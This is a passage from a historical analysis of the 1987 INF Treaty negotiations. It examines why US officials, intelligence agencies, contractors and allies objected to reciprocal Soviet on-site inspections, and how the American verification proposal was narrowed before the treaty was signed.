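Moscow accepted a substantial part of the American demands. It had agreed to mandatory inspections on Soviet soil, including at missile bases, factories, test ranges and training centres. It had also agreed to let Americans watch the destruction of the missiles, and had largely accepted that they would check the initial inventory. The two sides had not settled the amount of notice, the inspection quotas or the inspectors' freedom to look inside buildings and containers. The only Soviet terms on record for undeclared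 sites concerned American bases abroad and the land around missile bases in allied countries. No known Soviet text from these months gave American inspectors the right to enter an undeclared site inside the Soviet Union.

Washington began to worry about reciprocity even though Moscow had not fully accepted the American demands. In its counter-proposals, Moscow had already named the places its inspectors wanted to enter, including private American factories and property belonging to NATO allies.

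## Objections from American agencies, contractors and allies

Some people in Washington foresaw trouble within days of the March proposal. Shultz said that verification was easy to talk about, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987). Pete Wilson, a Republican senator from California, had been mayor of San Diego, a city with many defence plants. He agreed that a treaty needed on-site inspection but predicted that it would be "one hellish problem".

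By the summer of 1987 the administration was arguing internally about inspection. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, told defence reporters over breakfast that the prospect of Soviet inspectors walking around American production plants was dividing the intelligence community and raising questions in the "minds of some of our allies". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his remarks in its *In Focus* column, datelined 5 August 1987. It described two of the stricter plans under study, one for suspect-site inspections at two hours' notice and the other for six teams of 100 inspectors stationed in each country. Carlucci confirmed that the two-hour rule was in dispute and might not survive. He said parts of the intelligence community wanted "some exemptions". He thought it too early to judge whether the inspection terms were too intrusive or not intrusive enough.

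The details of these plans are less certain than the dispute itself, which Carlucci described on the record about three weeks before Washington revised its proposal. In March officials had spoken of about 200 resident monitors on each side, not 600, and in September Time gave the notice period as 24 hours. Time thought Shevardnadze's offer of 6 August on chemical weapons had prompted the Americans to ease their demands. That offer may have made the matter more urgent, but Carlucci spoke before it, and parts of the intelligence community were already resisting then.

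Short notice created a problem even for hosts that complied with the treaty. With two hours' warning, an American factory manager could do little to conceal secret work unrelated to the treaty, just as a Soviet manager could do little to hide an illegal missile.

### Intelligence sites and weapons laboratories

Four agencies demanded a ban on suspect-site inspections wherever inspectors might observe sensitive intelligence-gathering equipment or nuclear weapons technology, according to a Washington Post report that the Los Angeles Times published on 25 August as *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*. They were the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Department of Energy, which is responsible for making American nuclear warheads.

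Anywhere-anytime inspection risked exposing the methods of the CIA and the NSA. A listening station is most useful while its targets do not know what it can intercept, and a trained visitor can learn a lot from the outside of a building. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported that American officials planned for their inspectors to note radio antennas, types of radar and unusually heavy power lines at Soviet bases. One analyst recalled that before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 his colleagues had identified Soviet aircraft shipments from the shape of the crates alone. Soviet inspectors could use the same techniques at an American site.

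The Department of Energy had warhead designs to keep secret. The American wording from June protected private companies, but it left the government's own weapons laboratories open to inspection if the Soviets could claim that a missile might be there.

Exemptions would have solved the agencies' problem, but under reciprocity Moscow could have exempted its own intelligence and nuclear sites. The host would also have had to decide which areas were sensitive, since only the host knew what was in them. This would have restored the right to refuse inspection of the most secret places in both countries.

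There is good evidence that the agencies resisted, although it comes from officials' descriptions and not the agencies' own papers. The Post's sources were anonymous, but Time also named the CIA and the FBI, and Carlucci had publicly confirmed the dispute. The administration later acknowledged the concern in its *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, which lists the protection of "sensitive intelligence and defense facilities" among the aims of the short-notice inspection rules.

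In August 1985 the CIA's director and deputy director received a brochure on inspection, preserved in the agency's *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (1985). The covering note expressed a "basic concern" about arms-control deals with a large country that was "inherently hostile and neurotic about secrecy".

Carlucci did not explain why the intelligence community was divided. The most likely reason is that it had secrets to guard but also had to estimate Soviet missile numbers. Carlucci admitted that the government did not know how many hidden missiles there might be, and analysts working on that question would have wanted more access to Soviet sites.

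### The FBI and the resident inspectors

The FBI's problem was the number of Soviet inspectors its agents would have to watch. In 1986 the United States had expelled 13 Soviet diplomats from San Francisco and cut the consulate there from 41 people to 26. Six teams of 100 would have brought in 600 inspectors, about 23 times the number of people left at the consulate. The Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared* reported in 1988 that the FBI had about 1,000 agents in California, roughly a quarter of them in counterintelligence. It also reported that the Soviet Union traditionally gave about 35% of its diplomatic posts to intelligence officers. If the same share had applied to the inspectors, about 210 of them would have been intelligence officers.

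The bureau was already under pressure. In October 1986 the Senate intelligence committee had found the government's counterintelligence programme inadequate and put the damage from recent spy cases at billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Charges Spy Damage Total in Billions* (1986).

The location of the plants was also a concern. In the newspaper article *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* (1988), published after the treaty came into force, one official explained that the Soviets had agents and listening posts on both coasts but none in "middle America", where the missile plant at Magna, Utah, was located. Other officials worried that a Soviet engineer living at the plant could turn equipment from a local electronics shop into an eavesdropping device in his private quarters, which American guards had no right to enter. A short visit to a suspect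 site would not have allowed this, so the FBI had at least as much reason to object to permanent monitors as to surprise inspections.

### Unrelated weapons programmes

Weinberger stated the Defense Department's objection on 25 August, the day American negotiators presented the revised plan. He told the Los Angeles Times that a treaty had to be verifiable, but that the Soviets must not use inspection to acquire "a great deal more of our technology" and other secrets unconnected with arms agreements. Reagan had already made the decision Weinberger was defending, so the interview is better evidence of Weinberger's reasons than of his influence on it.

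A Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors "tramping through" a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Martin Marietta made the Pershing II in Orlando, Florida. The treaty was about to abolish that missile, so its secrets would soon matter less, but defence plants commonly work on several weapons at once.

Pentagon officials worried most about highly secret "black" programmes, such as the development of "stealth" aircraft that radar can hardly detect. Their other concerns included weapons-guidance radar, advanced computer data and even ordinary information about efficient factory design. One senior official argued that the Soviets did not need inspections to find American treaty violations, because a reporter at congressional hearings could keep track of them. Soviet inspectors could therefore spend their visits looking for other things, while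 American inspectors would have to check for violations.

The argument is slightly oversimplified, because Congress did not discuss black programmes in public and an illegal American missile programme would presumably have been one. But the worry about unrelated weapons had some basis. In the autumn, the Soviets demanded access to plants that made sea-launched cruise missiles, which the treaty did not cover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Believed Near on Missile Plant Inspection*.

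Other Pentagon officials had been confident in March. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that the United States had more to learn from inspections than the Soviet Union did because it was the more open society. He added that nobody was going to hand inspectors "the blueprints for weapons". A verification expert in the department insisted that his colleagues were not afraid of the Soviets accepting and that the benefits would far outweigh the risks. Both men spoke when few officials expected Moscow to accept the package in full. They also worked on arms control, and the people responsible for particular weapons programmes may never have shared their view.

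### What the manufacturers stood to lose

Missile manufacturers worried about protecting trade secrets, but they could also lose future contracts because of inspection. The best-documented case is General Dynamics in San Diego, which made launch vehicles for ground-launched cruise missiles in Building 3 of Convair Plant 19. The company was also competing for a contract to make rail launchers for the MX, a new intercontinental missile outside the treaty, and hoped to make them in Buildings 1 and 2.

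In December 1987, after the treaty was signed, Senator Wilson wrote to Reagan that the State and Defense departments disagreed about the plant. State Department officials had told him that the Soviets could inspect only Building 3, while senior Defense Department officials believed that the treaty let them inspect all three buildings. If the Defense officials were right, Wilson wrote, the Air Force obviously could not give General Dynamics the MX work there. The company could thus have lost business before inspections began, because of what inspectors might see. Its spokesman said only that the company hoped any uncertainties would be resolved "to the satisfaction of all concerned", according to the newspaper report *State, Defense Depts. Differ on Soviet Plant Inspections*.

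Plant 19 was a declared site, so the Air Force could have avoided the difficulty by choosing another plant. Under a broad right to inspect suspect sites, moving the work would have helped less, because the Soviets could have asked to see the other plant too.

The evidence that contractors lobbied against the inspections is weak. It consists of remarks about the companies by a senator and Pentagon officials, and the "people" exasperated by the Martin Marietta plan were the Pentagon's own. These accounts include no statement against the inspections from a manufacturer. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987) reports that in November Shultz refused to name the plants the Soviets would inspect until the government had notified the companies, which does not suggest that the companies had played a large part in the talks. They may still have complained privately, since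 they depended on the Pentagon for their business and had little to gain from a public quarrel with it.

Inspection also brought work to some contractors. Hughes supplied the technicians, translators and cooks for the American monitoring team at Votkinsk, according to the newspaper article *25 Technicians 'Willing to Sacrifice' Will Go to the Soviet Union*.

The chemical industry was more open about its concerns. Its main American trade association publicly supported a ban on chemical weapons but warned that inspectors might take companies' proprietary information. In *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, arms-control analyst and lawyer Burrus Carnahan cites an industry warning that losing trade secrets "can cripple even a giant company" and may destroy a smaller one. Missile makers could have suffered similar losses, but their main customer was already objecting.

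### The allies' territory

Britain and West Germany objected to Soviet inspections of suspected American missile sites near their own sensitive military bases. An inspector looking for a cruise missile might also see a British airfield or a West German radar station. This worry was realistic because the Soviets demanded access to any site within the deployment areas, whoever owned it.

The five host countries would have to admit Soviet inspectors but, unlike the United States, would gain no right to send their own to the Soviet Union, because the treaty was between Washington and Moscow. This still mattered under the narrower treaty, because 12 of the 25 American sites that it opened to inspection were in Europe. Washington also could not sign away another country's right to control its borders. If Bonn had turned an inspection team back, the United States would have been in breach of a promise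 that it could not keep without Bonn's cooperation.

The allies raised objections before the March proposal, and Adelman then declared them "all aboard". Their renewed doubts in August suggest either that they had agreed reluctantly or that agreeing had seemed less risky while the Soviets were unlikely to accept. This evidence, too, comes mostly from American officials and reporters and includes no statement from London or Bonn, though Carlucci spoke about the allies on the record.

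### The Fourth Amendment and private property

Letting Soviet inspectors onto private property also raised a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court generally requires the government to have a warrant before it enters private premises without the owner's consent. In 1975 a business owner named Barlow turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who tried to enter the non-public area of his business without a warrant. The Court ruled for Barlow in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* recounts the case.

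If a federal safety inspector needed a warrant, a Soviet officer brought in by the federal government would seem to need one too. A treaty could not remove the requirement, because treaties may not override the Constitution. The Supreme Court allowed some warrantless inspections in closely regulated trades, such as selling liquor or firearms. A lawyer could argue that missile manufacturing belonged in this group, but that argument would not cover unrelated businesses, such as a cereal factory.

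A warrant requirement conflicted with the American proposal. A judge has to hear reasons before issuing a warrant and may refuse, but in March an American official had said that refusing an inspection would itself be "a violation of the treaty". An American judge could therefore have put the United States in breach by deciding that the Soviets had not given good enough grounds. Even a judge who approved the request might have needed more than two hours.

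Legal scholars had known about the constitutional problem for decades. Louis Henkin published *Arms Inspection and the Constitution* in 1960, but much of the detailed work appeared only after the treaty was signed. In *Arms Control Inspection*, Koplow (1988) concluded that the United States could carry out many kinds of inspection on its territory, but that others would require a warrant and a few would be unconstitutional in any form. He recommended that American negotiators use the Fourth Amendment to decide what to propose. In 1987 they had made the proposal first and mostly left the legal questions until later.

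Inspections also raised a problem of compensation, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and American law treats trade secrets as property. A court could not restore the secrecy of a manufacturing process once an inspector had taken the details home. Carnahan argued that confidentiality rules would be ineffective unless governments punished inspectors who broke them or compensated the owners. But inspectors normally have immunity from prosecution so that the host country cannot intimidate them. The INF Treaty provided for waivers of that immunity, so an injured American company in effect depended on Moscow being willing to let its own inspector face trial.

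Senator Bumpers called for legislation, but Pentagon officials doubted that new laws were necessary. They may have been right about plants under government contract, since the owners could consent to inspection, but Bumpers had the better argument on other private property. Congress later passed such a law for chemical weapons inspections, which allows officials to seek a warrant if the owner withholds consent. *22 USC 6725* requires the warrant application to specify what the inspectors will search. For some types of plant, the application must also show that the visit will not take the national total of routine inspections above 20 a year.

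The constitutional problem could have been solved, but this would have taken time and required a judge's approval before inspectors could enter a factory. The American wording of June avoided most of the problem by limiting inspections to government facilities, but this limit did nothing to address the objections of the CIA, the NSA or the Department of Energy.

### Whether the fears were reasonable

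American officials had good reason to expect that the Soviets would use inspections for espionage. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes a campaign that brought Moscow thousands of pieces of Western equipment and tens of thousands of documents a year. In the early 1980s, the campaign benefited more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. Much of the detail came from a KGB officer who worked secretly for French intelligence under the code name Farewell. General Dynamics and Martin Marietta were among the top 100 American targets.

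The Soviets also had a record of using inspection jobs as cover. The Soviet Chamber of Commerce employed inspectors to examine imported goods, and the State Department believed that a third of the chamber's officials were known or suspected intelligence officers, according to Manufacturing Week's *Report Criticizes Soviet Business Group* (1987). A defector told the Americans that Soviet visitors to aircraft plants had worn shoes with adhesive soles to pick up metal filings, which revealed the alloys in use. This is one man's account, but officials who believed it would not have been reassured by a promise to lock up blueprints.

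Some evidence suggests a smaller risk. About 90% of what Soviet intelligence collected in the West was unclassified, often from technical publications, so inspectors would have added to an already very large flow of information. But the remaining 10% consisted of stolen documents and illegal exports, the kind of material that Weinberger and the agencies wanted to protect.

Shortly after the treaty was signed, most experts saw no obvious advantage for either side in this sort of spying. William Harris of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government, expected the Soviets to gather more information but the Americans to get more use out of each piece, because the Americans knew less to begin with. These experts were judging a treaty that opened 25 declared American sites to inspection, so their view is weak evidence about the March proposal, which would have let the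 Soviets choose where to look.

The fears were therefore strongest about the most ambitious parts of the March proposal. Baker and colleagues had expected little loss of secrets at the Pershing garrisons, and nothing officials said in 1987 contradicts them. A secret aircraft plant or a listening station was much more vulnerable, and inspecting it was less likely to reveal a violation. Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, another research institute, had argued in March that inspectors could usefully count missiles at a factory, but he saw no point in searching for hidden ones. He said the Americans could inspect a great many secret sites without ever knowing whether they had found everything, while the Soviets inspected American sites in return.

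Krepon understates the value of deterrence. A right to inspect suspicious sites can discourage a government from hiding missiles there, even if the right is never used. But to deter cheating at the most secret Soviet sites, Washington would have had to open its own to inspection, and the agencies that ran them were unwilling.

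## How the American proposal was cut between August and December 1987

Reagan resolved the dispute over the weekend of 22 and 23 August 1987 by approving a much smaller set of inspection demands. American negotiators presented the reduced demands in Geneva on 25 August, just under five weeks after Gorbachev had accepted double global zero. Before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December, the two sides restored part of what Washington had cut.

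### The revision of 25 August

In the new plan, the United States no longer asked to station monitors at the plants that made, assembled and maintained the missiles. It also sharply scaled back its proposal for short-notice visits to places where one side suspected a violation.

Accounts differ on how much of the second right survived. Phyllis Oakley, a State Department spokeswoman, told the Los Angeles Times that each side could still make surprise inspections of facilities where it suspected illegal activity, though far fewer than under the March plan. According to a Heritage Foundation paper dated 28 August, inspectors could make short-notice visits only to a "handful" of declared sites that the two governments had selected in advance, and only for the first five to ten years after the missiles were gone. They could make no such visits in Europe.

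Both descriptions could be accurate if Oakley meant illegal activity at a declared site, such as missiles returning to an old SS-20 base. In that case, the United States had already dropped its demand for the right to enter undeclared sites by 25 August, and her wording obscured this. The Heritage Foundation distrusted the emerging treaty and had a motive to make the revision look weak. But its account is more detailed, and the signed treaty also allowed short-notice visits only at sites the two governments had listed.

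According to Time, the Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov praised the American decision to drop the wider inspection right and said that, given this change, the diplomats in Geneva could solve the remaining problems. His reaction is consistent with the treaty drafts, in which Soviet negotiators had never offered inspection of undeclared sites on their own territory.

### The draft treaty of 14 September

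The Americans put the new position into treaty language on 14 September, the day before Shultz and Shevardnadze began three days of talks in Washington. Under the new draft, both countries would destroy their longer-range missiles within three years and their shorter-range ones within one. Neither could produce, modernize or flight-test such missiles again. In a statement that day, Reagan (1987) called the inspection terms "tailored to a double global zero outcome" and the most stringent of any arms control agreement in history. He repeated that having no treaty was better than having one the United States could not effectively verify, but he did not say how many inspections he proposed.

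The draft came with the inspection protocol, the rules for conducting a visit, which the Americans had left unwritten in March. The administration had first worked through it with the five European host countries, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Under the protocol, a team would arrive at a site within a few hours of naming it. Inspectors could look inside any structure or container that might hide a missile, a launcher or a missile stage (one of the rocket sections that burn in turn). They could bring their own equipment, and the inspected country could not cancel an inspection that had begun.

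The protocol also protected the host country by including safeguards for sensitive information at the site and requiring inspectors not to interfere unnecessarily with other work there. In March Washington had asked for a very broad right of inspection without settling how anyone would use it. By September it was proposing a much narrower right with detailed rules, partly because Soviet teams would be using the same rules in Britain, West Germany and the United States.

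In October the Americans made a smaller concession. They offered to let each host fly inspection teams to the site in its own aircraft if Moscow accepted the American position on the other inspection procedures. A host could delay its own aircraft, so the offer was safe only if the treaty set a deadline for the teams' arrival.

### The return of factory monitoring

Oakley had said in August that monitors at the missile factories were no longer necessary because a total ban would require the two countries to dismantle the factories. That reasoning made sense for a plant that made only banned missiles, but Votkinsk also assembled the SS-25, which the Soviet Union could keep producing under the treaty.

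The Soviets had also not yet agreed to stop producing the banned missiles. They wanted to spread the reductions over five years, long enough that test flights would have had to continue to keep the remaining missiles reliable. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explains that a complete ban on production and testing became possible only when the two sides settled on three years, the period the Americans had proposed. The Soviets accepted that period when Shultz visited Moscow on 22 and 23 October. The Americans had therefore given up the factory monitors about two months before they secured the production ban that was supposed to replace them.

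Shortly before that visit, the Soviets told the Americans that the first stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 were "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable". An inspector could not easily tell them apart by eye, so if Votkinsk went on making first stages for the SS-25, it would be hard to verify that none of them ended up in an SS-20. The resemblance cannot have been a complete surprise, because the Heritage Foundation had pointed out in August that the two missiles' launchers and bases looked much alike, and that the Soviets had already converted some SS-20 bases for the newer missile.

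American negotiators now pressed for inspection of SS-25 production, and the Soviets responded by demanding access to American plants that made cruise missiles. Max Kampelman, who led the American delegation in Geneva, and Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet first deputy foreign minister, narrowed the differences in several meetings in November. Even then, a State Department official told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets had accepted, while a White House official said the matter was "not nailed down". The Soviets agreed in the final minutes of the session on 24 November.

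A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets had expected Washington to drop the demand rather than admit Soviet inspectors to American plants. "They thought we were just bluffing," he said. The Soviets had some reason to expect this, because Washington had withdrawn the same demand three months earlier, and American officials had told the press that the main reason was opposition to Soviet inspectors.

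The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says instead that the Soviets proposed the monitoring at Votkinsk, returning to "what was originally a US idea". This version is hard to dismiss because the agency had no obvious motive to credit Moscow with something that American negotiators had won. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and inclined to boast, but they spoke during the talks, and the newspaper reported in two different weeks that the Americans were pressing. Both accounts may be partly right. The Americans could have demanded access to the plant after the October disclosure, and the Soviets could then have proposed portal monitoring as the form of access, with an equivalent right for themselves in the United States.

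Reporters struggled to identify which American plant the Soviets would inspect. The first reports pointed to factories in Southern California that made cruise missiles. On 25 November the Los Angeles Times named Martin Marietta's Pershing II plant in Orlando as the likely choice and a plant in Colorado as another possibility, then printed a correction the next day. The treaty instead assigned the Soviets Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had produced stages for the Pershing II and was by then producing stages for other missiles.

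The choice of Magna follows from the wording of the treaty, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]* (1987). The treaty let each side monitor any factory where the other assembled a ground-launched ballistic missile with a stage that looked like a stage of a banned one. If a country had no such factory, the other side could monitor an agreed plant that used to make the banned missiles. Votkinsk met the first condition but no American plant did, so Magna was chosen under the second. Both countries would lose the right to monitor if, after the first two years, neither assembled a lookalike missile for 12 months in a row. Soviet inspectors could therefore have had to leave Magna, in Utah, because production had stopped at Votkinsk, in the Urals. Monitoring Magna did allow the Soviet Union to check that Pershing stages were not leaving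 the plant again, but its main function was to give the Soviet Union the same right as the United States.

Each side's 30 inspectors at the gates could use imaging equipment to look through the wall of every missile canister that came out. Eight times a year they could have a canister of a certain size opened at one end to measure the stages inside. They could not enter the production areas.

The United States accepted resident Soviet inspectors beside a working American missile plant, in a part of the country where counterintelligence officials particularly did not want them. The arrangement was still much smaller than the permanent presence the United States had proposed in March.

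### The terms of the signed treaty

Article XI of the treaty allowed each country 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to ten, for a total of 185 over 13 years. Neither side could use more than half of a year's quota in any one European country where the other had based its missiles, so in the early years the Soviets could make at most ten such visits a year to West Germany. The August plan, as the Heritage Foundation described it, had made a second cut by ruling out short-notice visits in Europe altogether. The final treaty partly reversed that cut.

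The inspectors could visit listed missile bases and support facilities, as well as former ones. The treaty excluded missile production plants from these inspections, so it needed a separate arrangement for Votkinsk. Inspectors could make short-notice visits to the General Dynamics works in San Diego because the exclusion did not cover plants that made launchers. Launch sites for research rockets were exempt. An American inspection official said, in remarks published by the National Academies, that the treaty was not "in any fashion" an anyplace, anytime regime, and that he could inspect only the 133 places on its list. At the permitted rate, American teams would have needed almost eight years to visit each of those places once at short notice.

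Press reports made the system sound broader than it was. In November the Los Angeles Times wrote of five inspections a year at "suspect sites". Later that month it reported that the treaty would let inspectors visit places where one side suspected the other of hiding missiles, but added that they could visit only facilities that had been associated with the missiles. Inspectors could not visit any other place, even if they suspected that missiles were hidden there.

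According to the newspaper, an inspection team had four hours after landing to name its destination. The host then had nine hours to get the team there and, starting one hour after the announcement, could not remove any banned item from the site, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988). The team could stay for 24 hours, plus eight more if the host agreed.

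The treaty also made some of the places that inspectors could not enter easier to see from space, to compensate for the lack of access. Six times a year, the United States could pick an SS-25 base that had never held SS-20s. Within six hours the Soviets had to open the garage roofs, roll out the missiles on their launchers and leave them in the open until 12 hours after the request. A senior American official promised reporters that the sun would be shining and the satellites would be in position. This right would last three years at most, and end sooner if a treaty on long-range weapons came into force. In a separate exchange of letters on 7 December, the Soviets allowed up to six inspections of silos that had once held the SS-4, an older banned missile.

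Between March and December the American terms changed as follows:

| | Proposal of March 1987 | August revision and September draft | Signed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect sites | Visits to undeclared sites, with no right of refusal | Far fewer visits, according to Oakley; declared sites only, according to the Heritage Foundation | No right to visit undeclared sites |
| Factory monitoring | Permanent presence at key installations, with about 200 people a side at 6 to 14 facilities | Dropped | 30 inspectors a side at one plant each, Votkinsk and Magna, for up to 13 years |
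| Notice | "Short notice"; later press reports ranged from 2 to 24 hours | A few hours between naming the site and arriving | Arrival within 9 hours of naming the site |
| Quotas | A quota for suspect sites by June, with no number made public | No number made public | 20 short-notice visits a year, then 15, then 10 |
| Places covered | Declared sites, and suspect sites in the two countries and the host countries | A few preselected declared sites, none in Europe, according to the Heritage Foundation | Listed and former sites, except missile production plants, in the two countries and the European countries that had hosted missiles |

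### Whether a total ban explains the cuts

The administration said publicly that nothing had been lost. Oakley said the United States "has not softened or backed off" its inspection measures. She and Terry Shroeder, the spokesman for the American delegation in Geneva, argued that a ban is easier to police than a limit of 100 warheads, because a country has fewer opportunities to cheat once it has given up a whole class of missiles and the bases and factories that support them.

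Officials who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post ranked the reasons differently. In the version of its report that the Los Angeles Times carried on 25 August, they said the main reason for the change was that American intelligence agencies and European allies objected to Soviet inspections of sensitive Western facilities, and that the total ban was a secondary reason. Oakley rejected the newspaper's interpretation the same day.

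The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's later history of the talks is closer to the anonymous officials' account than to Oakley's. According to the history, Washington re-examined suspect-site inspection after Moscow accepted double global zero. Because any such right would be reciprocal, Washington weighed Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" against the benefits for verification. It concluded that inspections "short of 'anywhere, anytime'" served American interests better on balance. The history is a stronger source than either of the August statements because the agency wrote it as a classified paper for senators and had no need to admit that American secrets had played a part in the decision.

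The official explanation accounts well for the decision to drop factory monitoring, since with production banned there would be no legal missiles to count at the factory gates. Later events also support it. When the Americans learned that SS-20 production could continue under cover of the SS-25, they asked for factory monitors again and accepted Soviet monitors in return. If the wish to keep Soviet inspectors out had been the only cause of the August cut, Washington would probably have looked for another solution.

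The same reasoning explains the loss of suspect-site inspection less well. Under either a ban or a limit, only an inspection of undeclared places could find a missile hidden in a warehouse. A ban might justify fewer visits to suspect sites, as Oakley said, but it does not justify eliminating them. It also does not explain why short-notice visits in Europe disappeared from the August plan, if the Heritage Foundation described that plan correctly. British and West German objections easily explain that change.

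The dates do not show which cause came first. Gorbachev's announcement of 22 July made a total ban possible, which reduced the value of suspect-site inspection. It also made a treaty likely within months, which gave the agencies their first pressing reason to think about Soviet inspectors inspecting their facilities. Carlucci described their resistance in early August, two weeks after the announcement, and Reagan approved the new plan less than three weeks after that. Either cause alone would have produced a revision at about this time.

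American negotiators had been saying since April that a ban would simplify verification, so Shroeder was right that the argument was not an excuse invented in August. But they had not said then that simplification would mean giving up access to undeclared sites. West Germany had objected to Soviet visits before the March proposal went to Geneva, and Washington had gone ahead anyway. Most likely, the two causes worked together. The ban made factory monitors look unnecessary and made suspect-site inspection easier to give up, but the main reason for giving it up was probably the prospect of Soviet inspectors at American and allied facilities.

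### Nitze's defence

Paul Nitze gave the fullest official defence of the narrower inspections in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 15 December 1987, a week after the signing. He had led the American delegation when the INF talks began in 1981 and was now special adviser to Reagan and Shultz on arms control. The text of his speech is among the papers released with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

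Nitze began by saying that the United States negotiates arms treaties to limit what an adversary can do militarily, and inspects to make sure that the treaties achieve this. It therefore has to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond, an ability that also discourages the other side from cheating. Nitze said that this was what Reagan meant by "effective verification", and that the treaty provided it. American inspectors would count the Soviet missiles, watch their destruction, confirm that none were left and return on short notice to check that none had come back. They would also monitor the plant that had assembled the SS-20 and could most readily do so again.

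He then said that all this did not guarantee that the Soviets could not hide a missile somewhere on their territory, and that only "anytime, anywhere inspections without a possibility of refusal" could offer any hope of such a guarantee. The administration believed that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was "not in our own interests".

Finally, he argued that the United States did not need the guarantee. If the Soviets secretly kept some missiles, the United States would detect any effort to test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases to support them. Without tests, training or bases, the force would soon lose its military significance. The treaty therefore met the standard of effective verification even though a few missiles might go undetected.

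Nitze gave a much franker account than Oakley did. He conceded that the United States had given up the only inspection that might have found a hidden missile, and said it did so because of what Soviet inspectors could do with the same right.

His argument about hidden missiles is also serious. Solid evidence of a secret force would most likely come from the activity needed to keep it usable, which satellites and listening posts are good at detecting. The argument's weak point is the SS-25, which was legal. If its launchers and bases were very similar to the SS-20's, as the Heritage Foundation said, crews for a hidden SS-20 could have learned much of their work on it. American negotiators had also worried about a covert force. They at first opposed a Soviet request to destroy some of the missiles by launching them, because flight data could have helped the Soviets keep hidden ones reliable.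 They eventually allowed up to 100 such launches in the first six months, with strict limits on the data the missiles could transmit.

Nitze said that START, the talks on long-range missiles, needed suspect-site inspection because it would limit the number of weapons instead of banning them. The Soviets had agreed to such inspection there, at least in principle. This supports the official explanation for the cut, since Washington kept asking for suspect-site inspection where it was negotiating a limit. The support is not very strong, because a START treaty was still some way off and agreement in principle committed neither side to opening a particular building.

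The talks on chemical weapons, however, show that American officials did not regard a total ban as a sufficient reason to give up challenge inspection. The United States was seeking a complete worldwide ban on chemical weapons, and Nitze still welcomed Moscow's acceptance of mandatory challenge inspection with no right of refusal. The cases are not identical, since a country can make chemical weapons in ordinary-looking plants and needs no launchers or trained missile crews. Nitze also listed the protection of unrelated secrets during inspections among the problems that the chemical negotiators still had to solve.

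### Conservative and liberal criticism

Conservatives had attacked the revision as soon as it became public. James Hackett, a former arms control agency official now at the Heritage Foundation, complained to Time that the new arrangements "do not guarantee that the Soviets won't cheat". Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator from Utah who usually supported the White House, predicted "a hue and cry for stronger verification measures". The revision also went against Richard Perle's argument, made at the Pentagon in March, that the United States would learn more from mutual inspection than the Soviet Union would, because American society was already open. If he was right, each suspect-site inspection that Washington gave up was a net loss to American intelligence, regardless of its effect on compliance.

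Hackett's objection went beyond the August cuts. In the Los Angeles Times' *Kampelman Sees Hope for Strategic Arms Accord by Year's End*, he said that the treaty would be virtually unverifiable even under the stricter measures of March. He called it an agreement "based on trust of the Soviets", and he thought their record did not merit trust. Given that view, he had no reason to think that restoring suspect-site inspection would make the treaty acceptable.

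Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, on the opposite political side from Hackett, also thought that anywhere-anytime inspection would have added little certainty. He told the newspaper that the revision had made the treaty neither more nor less verifiable, and that the new plan was adequate to prevent any militarily significant cheating. He called some of the original demands "either nonsense or dangerous or both". In his opinion, the administration's talk of what it wanted had left it little room to back down, and "the Soviets called our bluff". He and Hackett disagreed about how much certainty a treaty needed, as did Nitze and the conservatives.

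Other supporters of arms control regretted the change, telling Time that the administration had missed a chance to set a precedent for strict verification in later treaties. The objection has some force, because a right that both sides had already accepted and used for INF missiles would have been easier to demand in the more important talks on long-range weapons. But it would also have set a precedent for Soviet access to American sites, and those talks covered weapons that the United States intended to keep.

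The conservative attack was awkward for Reagan because it drew on things he had said himself. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a Los Angeles Times commentary on the coming Senate debate, argued that years of claims, many of them Reagan's, that earlier treaties could not be verified had persuaded much of the public that only inspectors on the ground could prevent cheating. It said that on-site inspection therefore had to be prominent in the treaty for political reasons, and that the administration had oversold it. Nitze's defence depended on telling the same public that inspectors could not find everything, and that verification would also have to rely on satellites and the practical difficulty of keeping a secret missile force in working order.

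## What the narrower inspections found and what they could not reach

American inspectors made their first visit, to an SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia, on 2 July 1988 and finished in about eight hours. Over the next three years, teams checked the Soviet declaration site by site and watched the Soviets destroy the missiles it listed, much as Nitze had promised. Whether narrowing the inspections in August 1987 mattered depends on what lay outside the declared sites. Two disputes bear on this, one over SS-20s that Moscow may have left out of its declaration and the other over SS-23s in Eastern Europe that became known in 1990.

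### The inspection record

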